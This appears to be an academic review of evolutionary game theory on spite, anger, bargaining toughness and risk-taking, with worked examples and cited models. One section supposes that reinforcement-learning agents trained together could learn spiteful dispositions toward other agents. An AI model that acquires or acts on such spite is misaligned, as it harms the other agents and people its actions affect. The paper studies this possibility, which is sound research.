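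This objection does not undermine the deterrence example, because the indirect evolutionary approach separates material payoffs from preferences. A vengeful person prefers revenge, and the loss of 15 in material payoff affects only how well vengeful people do compared with others. Friedman and Singh's model works in the same way, with a preference for revenge that appears only after a betrayal. Frank would, however, have to stop describing anger as a force that overrides a rational choice. The proposal about conventions also bears on mimicry, because if a scowl gets its meaning from convention, its honesty may depend less on how hard it is to produce than on how a society treats people who scowl and then do nothing.

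### Does anger extract concessions?

Reed and DeScioli tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Before the proposal, the second player sent a written demand and a short video. This player was an actress working with the experimenters, trained to look angry or neutral.

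When the responder demanded at least 70%, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. People often refuse less than half anyway, so proposers probably believed the 50% demand whatever her expression. This supports the idea that anger adds credibility rather than merely intimidating people or winning sympathy. But the responder was an actress with a preset message, and her acted anger still won higher offers, which is a problem for the claim that anger is hard to fake.

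*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) tests a theory that threats can create credible commitments because anger depends on what a person expected to receive. The experiment supports the theory. In *Promises and Punishment* (2025), they link anger to the frustration of receiving less than expected. A promise raises expectations, so breaking it causes more frustration and makes the victim more willing to pay to punish. On this theory, what the two sides say to each other helps determine how angry one of them later becomes, so a person's temper is not fixed before the encounter.

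Aggression does not always deter. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* describes two experiments that varied the cost of escalation and whether a person's partner was aggressive or deferential. They tested a theory that predicts aggression will fail to deter aggressive partners when the cost of escalation is low. The results matched the theory's predictions when the cost was low or very high, but not when it was medium.

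People also seem to act on their anger when it cannot influence anyone. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, 60–70% of people rejected unfair offers when this left both sides with nothing. When rejection cost only the person rejecting and the proposer kept the money, 30–40% still rejected. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. In that last case, someone who used anger only to win concessions, or who only wanted to hurt the proposer, would have accepted the offer.

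## Spite, and whether rivals can see it

A spiteful agent, unlike a vengeful one, accepts a loss to hurt a rival that has done nothing to it. It is harder to see how spite could be an advantage than how vengeance could.

Güth and Yaari's 1992 paper, which started the indirect evolutionary approach, dealt with provoked harm. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes the paper's example, in which reciprocity, meaning returning good and bad treatment in kind, was stable. Other economists then used the approach to study agents that care about a rival's payoff unconditionally.

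### A game in which spite pays

Two agents each choose an action, a number that could stand for output, effort or investment. The material payoff of agent i is

u_i = a_i(κa_j + m − a_i)

Here m is a positive number that makes acting worthwhile, and κ (kappa) measures how the rival's action affects agent i. If κ is negative, each agent's action harms the other. For example, when two firms sell similar goods, more output from one lowers the price the other gets.

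Each agent tries to maximise its own material payoff plus α times its rival's:

V_i = u_i + α_i u_j

An egoist has α = 0, an altruist has a positive α, and a spiteful agent has a negative α. The agents see each other's α and play an equilibrium, in which each agent's action is the best reply to the other's, given its own preferences.

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used this game to compare altruism with self-interest, and did not consider negative values of α. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, did, and found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. For κ from −2 up to 1, leaving out zero, exactly one weight is stable:

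α* = κ/(2 − κ)

With κ = −0.5 and m = 1, α* is −0.2, so the stable type would give up to 0.2 of its own payoff to take 1 away from its rival. In a population of egoists, everyone plays 0.4 and earns 0.16. A spiteful entrant raises its action to 0.421, and the egoist it meets cuts back to 0.395, because the best reply to a higher action is a lower one. The entrant earns 0.1607 and its rival 0.1558. Nearly all the other egoists still meet each other and earn 0.16, so the spiteful type spreads.

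With κ = 0.5, each agent's action helps the other, and the same process selects altruism with α* = 1/3.

| Material payoff to | κ = −0.5 (entrant is spiteful) | κ = 0.5 (entrant is altruistic) |
|---|---|---|
| An egoist among egoists | 0.1600 | 0.4444 |
| The entrant, against an egoist | 0.1607 | 0.4463 |
| An egoist, against the entrant | 0.1558 | 0.4649 |
| The entrant's type, once everyone has it | 0.1563 | 0.4688 |

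Spite spreads and leaves everyone with 0.1563 instead of 0.16. A lone egoist cannot reverse this, since it would earn only 0.1558 among spiteful agents. Altruism makes everyone better off. It spreads even though the altruist earns less than the egoist it meets, because the altruist earns more than the average egoist, who is almost always dealing with another egoist.

The spiteful entrant gains because its rival retreats. The rival's loss is not itself part of the entrant's material payoff. Spite therefore works here as a commitment, much like throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken.

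The formula for α* follows from this. If agent i raises its action by a small amount, a rival with weight α changes its own action by κ(1 + α)/2 times that amount, and each unit of the rival's change alters agent i's payoff by κa_i. An agent that cared only about its material payoff but could commit in advance would take this effect into account. Agent i's preferences lead it to the same action if the incentive created by the weight it puts on its rival's payoff, ακa_j, equals the effect, κ²(1 + α)a_i/2. When both agents are of the same type, a_i = a_j, so α = κ(1 + α)/2, which gives α = κ/(2 − κ).

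### Rivals that yield and rivals that escalate

A population will not necessarily reach a stable type. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that for κ between −0.4 and 0.5, again excluding zero, a population that starts with every weight from −1 to 1 converges to α*. Both examples in the table have κ values just outside that range. The result holds for the replicator dynamics and for a wide class of other rules under which types with higher payoffs grow faster.

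Heifetz and colleagues also give a more general condition for the direction of the bias. For spite and altruism, the direction depends on how the rival responds, as Bester and Güth had found. Visible spite benefits an agent when doing more makes its rival want to do less (strategic substitutes), and visible altruism benefits it when doing more makes the rival want to do more too (strategic complements).

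In the externality game, κ determines both whether actions are harmful and how rivals respond, so harm and yielding always occur together. In other settings, harm can occur without yielding. Suppose two countries arm against each other, and each responds to new weapons by building more of its own. Each country's weapons harm the other, but the two countries' weapons are complements. A visibly spiteful country would then face a more heavily armed rival than a visibly restrained one would. By this condition, harmful competition selects for spite only if the rival backs down when pressed.

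Optimism is another bias that makes an agent act more aggressively. Heifetz and colleagues take the same game and let agents misjudge m, so that optimists overestimate the return on their own actions. With κ = −0.5 and m = 1, the population converges to agents that overestimate m by 5.3%. They earn 0.1551 each, even less than the spiteful population. With κ = 0.5, optimism also takes over, but it raises everyone's payoff. An optimist always acts more forcefully than a realist, and the rival's response favours the optimist whatever the sign of κ, because the rival does less when its action harms the optimist and more when it helps. Spite, by contrast, makes an agent more forceful only when κ is negative.

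### When nobody can see preferences

If the rival cannot see that the entrant is spiteful, it expects an egoist and stays at 0.4. The entrant plays 0.42 and earns 0.1596, less than the 0.16 it would have earned as an egoist. No preference would earn it more than egoism, because the rival stays at 0.4 whatever the entrant prefers, and the most profitable reply to 0.4 is 0.4.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, generalised this argument, showing that self-interested preferences are stable in a large set of environments when nobody can observe anyone's type. An earlier version of the paper also covers the case where types are visible. Self-interest can then be unstable if agents interact in subgroups.

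Ely and Yilankaya (2001) reached a similar conclusion about behaviour. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) summarises their result as showing that selection on hidden preferences leads to equilibrium play as if everyone cared only about fitness. The preferences themselves may differ. An agent that likes the number 0.4 would behave like an egoist in this population, so selection would not remove it.

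These results assume a large population that meets at random, and both conditions matter for spite. In the hidden case, the entrant earns 0.1596 and its rival earns 0.156. In a large population, the rival's loss hardly changes the egoists' average. But in a population of six, each egoist meets the entrant one time in five, and if the egoists keep playing 0.4, they average only 0.1592. Spite then spreads even though nobody can see it, because it lowers the egoists' average below the spiteful agent's payoff. With eleven agents the two types earn the same, and with more than eleven the egoists do better.

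Alger and Weibull report that when preferences are hidden and rare types meet their own kind more often than chance would suggest, selection favours partly moral preferences over purely selfish ones. People with these preferences give some weight to what would happen if others acted as they do. Spiteful agents do badly under these conditions because they suffer from each other's aggression.

### Why some bias nearly always survives

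Rivals may also recognise preferences only some of the time. If the spiteful entrant knows whether its rival has recognised it, recognition raises its payoff from 0.1596 to 0.1607, so spite is advantageous when rivals recognise it in more than about 38% of encounters. A much milder agent, with α = −0.02, needs to be recognised in only about 4%.

Milder spite needs less visibility because the loss from spite shrinks faster than the gain as spite weakens. With α = −0.2 and full visibility, the entrant loses about 0.0004 by acting more aggressively than is profitable against a fixed rival, and gains about 0.0011 from the rival's retreat. With a tenth of the spite, the loss is about a hundredth as large, but the gain is about a tenth as large.

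*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) showed that in almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of the bias benefits an agent whose rivals can see it. A bias has a direct effect, which is the loss from the agent's own distorted choice, and an indirect effect, which comes from its influence on what others do. When an agent is close to perfectly self-interested, the direct effect of a small bias is negligible, but the indirect effect usually isn't. Selection therefore does not lead to a population of pure payoff-maximisers.

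The theorem does not establish which biases survive. In a game where a little spite helps, a little altruism hurts, and the theorem covers both cases. It also applies to actions that can vary by small amounts, whereas players in Chicken can only swerve or go straight.

Heifetz and colleagues calculated that the stable degree of optimism falls from a 5.3% overestimate to 2.6% if agents see each other's preferences in only half of their encounters, and to 0.5% if they see them in only a tenth. The bias disappears only when preferences are never visible or when the agents' actions do not affect each other.

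Agents can fake the visible signs of spite as easily as those of anger, a problem that Heller and Mohlin addressed. Heifetz and colleagues point out that if signalling doesn't lower an agent's payoff, opponents will ignore the signal and play will return to the equilibrium among egoists.

A rival that can see spite may also be able to avoid it. In the externality game, an egoist earns 0.16 with another egoist and 0.1558 with a spiteful agent, so egoists that could choose their partners would choose each other. Spiteful agents would be left with each other, earning 0.1563, and would lose the advantage of being visibly spiteful. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models this kind of choice by requiring that no two agents could both do better by leaving their partners and pairing with each other. Selfishness is not always best in that model, because selfish pairs can get stuck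 in an inefficient equilibrium, but preferences for efficient outcomes can also fail to prevail.

### The secret handshake

So far the agents have differed only in α or in optimism, but Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed every possible preference over the outcomes of a game with finitely many actions. They found that when agents can see each other's preferences, a population is stable only if its outcome is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give everyone more if everyone used it.

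This would rule out the spiteful population, which earns 0.1563 when everyone could earn 0.1667 by playing 1/3. Robson had described the reason in 1990 with the image of a secret handshake, and it applies to the spiteful population as follows:

1. Everyone has α = −0.2, plays 0.417 and earns 0.1563.
2. A few entrants arrive that are indifferent between all outcomes, so no action goes against their preferences.
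3. When an entrant meets a spiteful agent, it plays 0.417 like everyone else. The spiteful agent's best reply is also 0.417, so both earn 0.1563.
4. When two entrants meet, they recognise each other, play 1/3 and earn 0.1667 each.
5. The entrants do as well as the spiteful agents in most encounters and better in the rest, so their share grows.

In Robson's version, only the entrants notice the handshake. In Dekel and colleagues' version, it doesn't need to be secret. Residents who see that they are facing an entrant still have no reason to change their behaviour, because they care only about the outcome and the entrant is playing the usual action.

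A population of egoists is vulnerable in the same way, since it also earns less than 0.1667. But an efficient population can also be unstable. Agents with α = 1, which value a rival's payoff as much as their own, would play 1/3 and earn 0.1667, but an egoist that met one would earn 0.184. So fully altruistic agents lose to egoists, egoists lose to spiteful agents, and spiteful agents lose to entrants with a handshake. Alger and Weibull note that in the finite games that Dekel and colleagues study, an efficient strategy is safe if it is also the only best reply to itself. Playing 1/3 fails that condition because the best reply to it is to play more than 1/3.

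### Spite towards outsiders

The handshake fails if residents treat newcomers differently. Herold and Kuzmics used nearly the same model as Dekel and colleagues, but let preferences depend on the opponent's type as well as the outcome. An agent can then be content with its own kind and want to harm everyone else.

Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 4 and the cooperator 0. Residents who cooperate half of the time earn 1.75 each on average. Entrants with a handshake could earn 2 each when they meet. But if the residents defect against outsiders, an entrant can earn at most 1 from a resident. While entrants are rare, they average barely more than 1 and die out. The residents lose little because they seldom meet an entrant.

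Herold and Kuzmics proved that a population can in this way sustain any symmetric outcome that gives each agent more than its minmax payoff, the most it can secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. This still holds if agents occasionally fail to see each other's types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the residents only need to recognize that an entrant is not one of them.

Preferences about preferences can be contradictory. Suppose one agent is happy exactly when the other is unhappy, and the other is happy exactly when the first is happy. Then the first is happy exactly when it is unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by making preferences depend on the opponent's type, which is a fixed label, rather than on the opponent's satisfaction.

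This result weakens the link between visibility and efficiency, because hostility to outsiders can protect a population that cooperates fully just as well as one that wastes most of what it could earn. Spite directed only at rare outsiders also does little harm to the agents who hold it, since they almost never have to act on it. An observer who saw only the residents' dealings with each other might not notice that they were spiteful.

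### Rivals that ignore the signal

All these models assume that agents respond to what they see, as the egoist does when it cuts back against a spiteful rival. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton ask what happens if agents can refuse to respond.

The model allows two kinds of agent. A rational agent has some weight α and plays its best reply to the opponent, as before. A fixed-action agent always plays the same action. Each agent can see its opponent's weight or fixed action before the game begins.

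If everyone else always plays 0.4, a spiteful entrant can't make its rival retreat, even when the rival can see its spite. The entrant plays 0.42 and earns 0.1596, the same as when its preferences were hidden, so ignoring spite protects the rival as well as being unable to see it.

An agent can also be aggressive by playing a fixed action. One that always plays 0.43 earns about 0.1607 against an egoist, the same as the spiteful entrant, because the egoist retreats from both. Egoists that adjust to their opponents are therefore vulnerable to both kinds of entrant, much as responsive agents were to hawks.

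Proposition 1 in the paper identifies the populations that can last in this larger set of strategies. One always plays the action that egoists would play against each other, here 0.4. The others consist of rational agents whose weight was already stable when fixed actions were not allowed, here α = −0.2. Both kinds are only neutrally stable, meaning that no entrant can do better but some can do equally well. No strategy is evolutionarily stable. Rational egoists can enter the population that always plays 0.4, because they play 0.4 there too. Agents that always play 0.417 can enter the spiteful population and earn the same 0.1563 as everyone else. Selection therefore does not eliminate spite and altruism, but they are no longer the only stable outcomes.

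DiGiovanni and colleagues then deduct a small amount from rational agents' payoffs for working out a best reply to each opponent. By Proposition 2, always playing 0.4 is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy, however small the deduction. A rational agent that enters a population playing 0.4 can earn at most 0.16 minus the deduction. In a population of rational spiteful agents, an agent that always plays 0.417 gets the same result without the deduction.

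Both propositions assume that each pair of preferences leads to exactly one equilibrium, so they do not apply directly to Hawk-Dove, which has several. DiGiovanni and colleagues also acknowledge that they make a substantial assumption in letting agents see their opponents' preferences, because agents often have reasons to deceive. They defend this assumption by citing earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly learn each other's preferences.

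### Many games and the cost of complexity

A fixed action is simple to use in one game but may suit another game badly. An agent that faces many games needs either a separate action for each or a general rule, such as a single weight α. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize a fixed-action agent for every different action it uses. A rational agent is given this penalty once, for α, plus a penalty for calculation.

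They simulated populations of 10 agents that split their time between two externality games with m = 1 and different values of κ. About half of the agents started out rational. In each of 30 rounds, every agent adopted the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent, except that with a probability that started at 1% and fell to zero, it adopted a random strategy instead. They set the penalty for calculation at 0.00001 and, for most comparisons, the penalty per action at 0.001 or 0.002, roughly the smallest value at which the population almost always ended up rational.

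| The two games | What evolved |
|---|---|
| κ = 0.001 and κ = −0.2 or lower, half of the time each | Spite, stronger the more harmful the second game |
| κ = 0.001 and κ = 0.2 or higher, half of the time each | Altruism, stronger the more helpful the second game |
| κ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5, half of the time each | Altruism |
| κ = −0.75 and κ = 0.05 | Spite, near full strength once the harmful game made up about a tenth of play |
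| κ = −0.05 and κ = 0.75 | Altruism, with the same pattern in reverse |

The agents apply the same weight in every game, so a minority of strongly harmful games can make them spiteful in mildly helpful ones. When harmful and helpful games are equally strong and equally common, altruism wins, probably because more is at stake in the helpful game, where egoists earn 0.44, compared with 0.16 in the harmful one.

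If one game was extremely rare, or the two were nearly identical, a single fixed action was good enough and the rational agents disappeared. Without a penalty per action, most populations settled on the fixed actions that egoists would choose, and total payoffs were close to the lowest in the experiment. When the games had κ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5, a penalty of 0.0015 was enough to make every population rational. This produced the highest total payoffs when up to 70% of the games were harmful, although at 70% the evolved weight was almost zero and payoffs hardly changed. When 90% were harmful, the rational populations were spiteful and total payoffs were again close to the lowest.

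The penalties in these simulations are large. At 0.001, the penalty for using one more action is 100 times the penalty for being rational, and more than the 0.0007 that a spiteful entrant gained over an egoist in the first example. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this may look unrealistic. They reply that an agent develops its ability to reason once but has to learn a separate habit for every situation and recognise when to use it. The real sizes of the two penalties are an empirical question, and the simulations show that the outcome depends on them.

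Complexity also makes the secret handshake harder to use. An agent that treats strangers and its own kind differently needs a more complicated strategy than one that always plays 0.4. Suppose the added complexity carries a penalty of 0.00002. Two entrants with a handshake each gain about 0.0067 by cooperating, but they seldom meet while they are rare, so the gain offsets the penalty only once they make up about 0.3% of the population. A single mutant would therefore fail, but a small group that arrived together might succeed. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that the fixed-action population resists rare entrants of this kind in a single game. They conjecture that rational populations with inefficient preferences would show similar resistance across many games.

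### Could reinforcement learning produce spite?

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their model might also apply to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. Reward would take the place of fitness in the model. Developers often penalise complicated strategies during training, and some researchers argue that neural networks favour simple functions anyway. Agents trained together on many related games might therefore learn one general attitude towards others' rewards, altruistic or spiteful depending on the games.

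The paper did not test this hypothesis on trained agents. It requires agents to learn or observe each other's preferences and adjust to them. If an agent trains only against opponents that never respond to its disposition, spite does not make them back down, so it has no strategic benefit for training to reinforce. The same is true of opponents that follow fixed rules, as some constrained AI agents might.

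*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) supports the more general point that learning from one's own reward need not produce lasting self-interest. In its model, agents adapt their strategies quickly, while the way they learn evolves slowly according to the payoffs it brings. Selfish learning is unstable in this model for much the same reason that egoism was unstable in the externality game. An agent's goal affects how its opponents adapt to it, and this indirect effect can be worth more than the payoff the agent gives up.

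## Toughness in bargaining

Bargainers can hold out for a larger share without wishing each other any harm. The risk is that they fail to agree and both get nothing. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, modelled this trade-off with two players who divide a pie of size 1. Each chooses a level of toughness, x for the first player and y for the second. More toughness brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely:

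- first player's share = x/(x + y)
- chance of breakdown = (x + y)/12

Both get 0 if talks break down, so the first player's average payoff is x/(x + y) − x/12.

The player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so less reason to become tougher. The only equilibrium is therefore an equal split. Both players choose a toughness of 3, half of all talks fail, and each player averages 0.25. The failure rate depends on the formula, and Rasmusen gives a version that brings it close to zero. The failure rate also rises with the number of players, reaching 90% with ten, because each player is then mostly risking the others' shares.

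### Why cautious bargainers get less

A risk-averse player values half a pie at more than half the value of a whole one, so risking that half for a larger slice is less attractive. Rasmusen calculated how tough players would be at different levels of risk aversion. The table compares players who are almost indifferent to risk with strongly risk-averse ones. The last two columns follow from the toughness levels.

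| Players | Toughness | Share of the pie | Talks that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risk-neutral | 3.00 each | 50% each | 50% | 0.25 each |
| Cautious / risk-neutral | 1.64 / 2.79 | 37% / 63% | 37% | 0.23 / 0.40 |
| Two cautious | 1.10 each | 50% each | 18% | 0.41 each |

The cautious player gets only 37% of the pie, but caution would not necessarily die out. Rasmusen did not study selection, but we can treat the average payoffs as fitness. A risk-neutral player who enters a cautious population earns 0.40, slightly less than the 0.41 that cautious players earn from each other. A cautious player who enters a risk-neutral population also earns less than the residents. Risk-neutral players therefore take over only if they start as more than about 40% of the population. This calculation assumes that players know each other's attitude to risk.

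Envy can also make up for caution. Bergman and Bergman (2000) describe this effect in *Ecologies of Preferences with Envy as an Antidote to Risk-Aversion in Bargaining*. Envious people lose money when they reject insultingly small offers, but when they make the offers, envy helps them overcome their risk aversion and drive a harder bargain, which raises their expected gain. The two effects can balance exactly, which leaves a stable but wasteful mixture of types.

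Players also become tougher if a breakdown only delays the deal. At a discount rate of 10% per round, the players in Rasmusen's model choose a toughness of 4.6, and about 77% of rounds end in breakdown. Each player's expected payoff, 0.38, is still higher than in the one-round game because they eventually agree.

### Demanding 70% of the pie

Toughness can also take the form of a fixed demand. Suppose that obstinate agents always demand 0.7 of the pie. Responsive agents recognise them and accept the remaining 0.3, but split the pie evenly with each other. When two obstinate agents meet, their demands add up to 1.4 and both get nothing. If a share q of the population is obstinate, the average payoffs are:

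- Obstinate: 0.7(1 − q)
- Responsive: 0.3q + 0.5(1 − q)

These are equal when q is 40%. Obstinate agents do better below that share and worse above it, so the population settles at 40%. Everyone then averages 0.42, compared with 0.5 if all agents were responsive, because 16% of meetings are between two obstinate agents, who both get nothing.

If obstinate agents demand some other amount d, above one half, their stable share is 2d − 1 and the average payoff is 2d(1 − d). With a demand of 0.9, 80% of the population are obstinate and everyone averages only 0.18. Higher demands make obstinate agents more common, whereas in Hawk-Dove a worse injury made hawks rarer. This is because an obstinate agent that demands more gets more from every responsive opponent, and still gets 0 when it meets another obstinate agent and the deal fails.

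### Insisting on half

This example allows only one obstinate demand. If an agent that demands 0.9 entered the population with 40% obstinate agents, it would get 0.9 from the other 60% and average 0.54, so the mixture would not last. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) lets obstinate agents with different demands compete. When the size of the pie is certain, selection favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

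*How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) describes the populations that last in this model. More than half of the agents always demand half of the pie, the rest are responsive, and everyone gets 0.5. If f is the share who always demand half, a newcomer who demands a larger amount d gets nothing from them and d from responsive agents, or d(1 − f) on average. Because f is above one half, this is less than 0.5 even if the newcomer demands the whole pie. A newcomer who demands less than half also earns less than 0.5. Commitment therefore protects the equal split, much as retaliation kept hawks out.

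The protection is weaker than it looks because responsive agents also earn 0.5 in this population, so selection does not stop them from spreading by chance. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents who copied successful strategies, with a 1% chance of adopting a random one instead. Without responsive agents, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. With them, the equal split in a typical run lasted until about period 25,000 and then collapsed for almost 10,000 periods.

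Before the collapse, responsive agents had replaced many of those who insisted on half. A few mutants who demanded the whole pie then did very well and spread quickly. Once they had driven out the responsive agents, they had nobody left to exploit, and almost every negotiation failed. The equal split returned only after a period of shifting demands.

The way agents learned affected how much they lost in such collapses. In one comparison, agents updated their strategies together every 50 periods. They averaged 0.46 when each copied the most successful agent in the whole population, but only 0.297 when each copied the best of five randomly chosen agents. Faster imitation led to more frequent collapses, but the population recovered much sooner.

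### When the size of the pie is uncertain

Insisting on half is less useful if nobody knows the size of the pie in advance. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. Two agents who insist on 0.5 fail to agree when the pie is 0.8, so each averages 0.25. A responsive agent that sees the size of the pie and takes what such an opponent leaves gets 0.3 or 0.7, which averages 0.5. Responsive agents therefore spread, but an agent that demands 0.7 can then take that amount from each of them.

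Ellingsen's result has the same pattern. When there is enough noise, flexible agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations end in conflict. The 1995 version of Ellingsen's paper explains that "flexibility attracts greediness".

### How greed can become stable

Even when everyone knows the size of the pie, the outcome can depend on how a responsive agent reacts to an opponent who demands all of it. The responsive agent gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, and in Dawid and Dermietzel's model it accepts. An agent that demands the whole pie then earns twice as much from each responsive agent as another responsive agent would, so responsive agents die out. The remaining agents can't make deals, and agents who settle for half can enter because they agree with each other.

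If responsive agents refuse instead, an agent who demands everything gets nothing, and the best greedy demand is slightly less than the whole pie. When agents can choose only multiples of 0.1, a population in which 80% demand 0.9 and 20% are responsive is stable. A newcomer who insists on half gets nothing from the greedy majority and averages 0.1, compared with 0.18 for the existing agents. If demands can be any multiple of 0.01, 98% of the population can end up demanding 0.99, and the average payoff falls to about 0.02. The equal split is still stable in both cases, so the result depends on the initial mix of strategies in the population.

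Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, also found that efficiency depends crucially on how players choose between two equally good options. Under some rules, the amount wasted approaches the entire pie as the number of possible demands grows without bound. Some waste remains as long as two players can have the same role. In Bourgeois contests, by contrast, one player was always the owner and the other the intruder, which prevented fights.

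### Moderate toughness

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, reached a milder conclusion. In their model, toughness varies by degrees, and opponents can see it and adjust to it. Under an important class of bargaining procedures, a population that starts with many degrees of toughness and softness ends up moderately tough.

Their starting point was evidence that people become tougher when they face an opponent. The endowment effect, for example, makes people value things more highly when they own them. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, explain how this can help a negotiator. A seller who overvalues an object can threaten more credibly to walk away, and so can a buyer who undervalues it.

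Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an object, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the standard equilibrium, where prices rise in a straight line with values, unbiased traders each gain 0.070 on average.

If the seller feels that the object is worth 0.1 more than it is, a buyer who knows this offers 0.025 more, and the seller averages 0.074. With a bias of 0.3, the seller averages only 0.065 because too many trades fail. If both sides can develop biases, the stable level is 0.1 for each. They then trade in 18% of meetings instead of 28%, and each averages 0.054.

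Toughness stays moderate here because each increase loses some trades, even with a soft opponent. In the pie example, by contrast, an obstinate agent that raises its demand from 0.7 to 0.9 loses no deals, because every responsive agent still accepts and it already had no deals with other obstinate agents. Its demand can therefore rise almost to the whole pie unless enough agents refuse to accept less than half. How tough agents become depends on whether flexible opponents have a limit and whether they can see the toughness.

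Changing the rules of trade can change the stable bias. Heifetz, Segev and Talley found that subsidizing completed deals can make negotiators tougher. Weaker property rights, such as joint ownership, can make them less tough.

### Toughness that opponents cannot see

Whether toughness is visible matters most when one side has to make an offer before learning whether the other will refuse it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) finds that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage version of the game with competing demands, where it can waste almost the entire pie. In the ultimatum game, where one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, selection eliminates tough behaviour unless the proposer can directly see that the responder will reject low offers. Being recognised mattered in the same way for the vengeful responders who refused an offer of 0.1.

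Repeated dealings can make up for players' inability to see each other's preferences. In Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, two players divide 10 units in each of 50 rounds, and each can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. They know nothing about each other's preferences, but they update their expectations from their partner's demands. Some players care only about what they receive, while fair-minded players also dislike inequality, whichever side it favours.

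| Total payoff over 50 rounds to | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| A fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

The fair-minded type earns more with either partner, so it takes over. Fair-minded players give in to a high demand only when they are almost certain that the partner will make it, while selfish players give in more readily. Unequal splits in mixed pairs therefore favour the fair-minded player more than three times as often as the selfish one. Two fair-minded players also reach a stable division after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players. This kind of toughness leaves the population better off because fair-minded players are reluctant to demand more than half as well as to accept less.

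### The cost of staying flexible

Flexible agents may also have a disadvantage that doesn't depend on what opponents know. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied negotiations in which some players are irrational and never change their demands. A rational player who may be facing one has to decide how long to hold out before conceding. They took the presence of these irrational players as given.

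In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) used evolution to explain why some bargainers follow fixed patterns of behaviour. They assumed that rational players' more sophisticated behaviour lowers their payoff. However small this reduction is, a stable population must include some players with fixed patterns. Stability also limits which patterns can coexist and how common each can be.

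Players who follow a fixed pattern are not necessarily greedy. In an earlier version of their paper, Abreu and Sethi report stable outcomes ranging from immediate agreement to the loss of everything the players could have gained. Players with fixed patterns are most common at the two extremes, where the players waste almost nothing or almost everything. A high proportion of inflexible bargainers therefore does not by itself show that bargaining is inefficient.

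Fixed patterns may lose the advantage of being simpler when agents face many different situations, as in some simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues. A fixed demand that works well in one market could fail in another where there is less to divide.

### Bargaining in the shadow of war

Failed negotiations between states can lead to war. In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, Little and Zeitzoff (2017) let actors' preferences about conflict evolve in a standard model of international bargaining. Irrationally tough actors win better bargains but also cause more wasteful conflict. The biases that evolve inevitably lead to some conflict, whereas selection in Ellingsen's model with a pie of known size leads to an equal split without conflict.

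Little and Zeitzoff's trade-off concerns an actor's own gains and losses. When an actor has few rivals, harming them can also give it an advantage, as happened with hidden spite in a population of six. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2015) studied small groups of players, such as the countries in a confined region. They found that selection makes players reject a wider range of peaceful divisions than they would if they cared only about their own material payoff.

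## Risk-taking when the winner takes all

A tough bargainer risks a breakdown to get a larger share. In some contests, such as a patent race between firms, one winner takes the whole prize. A player in such a contest can gain from taking a risk even if no rival knows about it, so this form of recklessness, unlike a threat, doesn't have to be visible to work.

Suppose ten players compete, the highest score wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Playing safe always scores 1. Gambling scores 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.6. If everyone plays safe, each player wins 10% of the time. If one player gambles, that player wins whenever the gamble succeeds, which is 30% of the time, and each of the other nine wins 7.8% of the time.

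Gambling therefore spreads. Once all ten players gamble, each again wins 10% of the time, but a player who went back to the safe entry would win only if the other nine all failed, which has a 4% chance (0.7⁹).

The players have gained nothing, and their average score has fallen from 1 to 0.6. Other people may still benefit, since the best of the ten scores now averages 1.94. The public would want the players to gamble if the entries were attempts at a vaccine and only the best one mattered, but not if they were ten bridges and people had to use all of them.

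### When risk-takers take over

Economists had long conjectured that in winner-take-all contests, risk-takers survive and cautious types die out. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that this is true only under certain conditions. In their main model, each agent inherits its parent's choice from a fixed set of lotteries and competes in a random group of m agents. The winner leaves m offspring and the losers leave none. A lottery takes over the population if, in every possible mixed group, the agents who choose it win more than their proportional share.

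For the gamble above, the outcome depends on group size. A lone gambler wins 30% of the time in a group of any size, but a lone safe player does much better against one or two gamblers than against nine.

| Group size | Proportional share | Lone gambler wins | Lone safe player wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 70% | Safe players take over |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 49% | Safe players take over |
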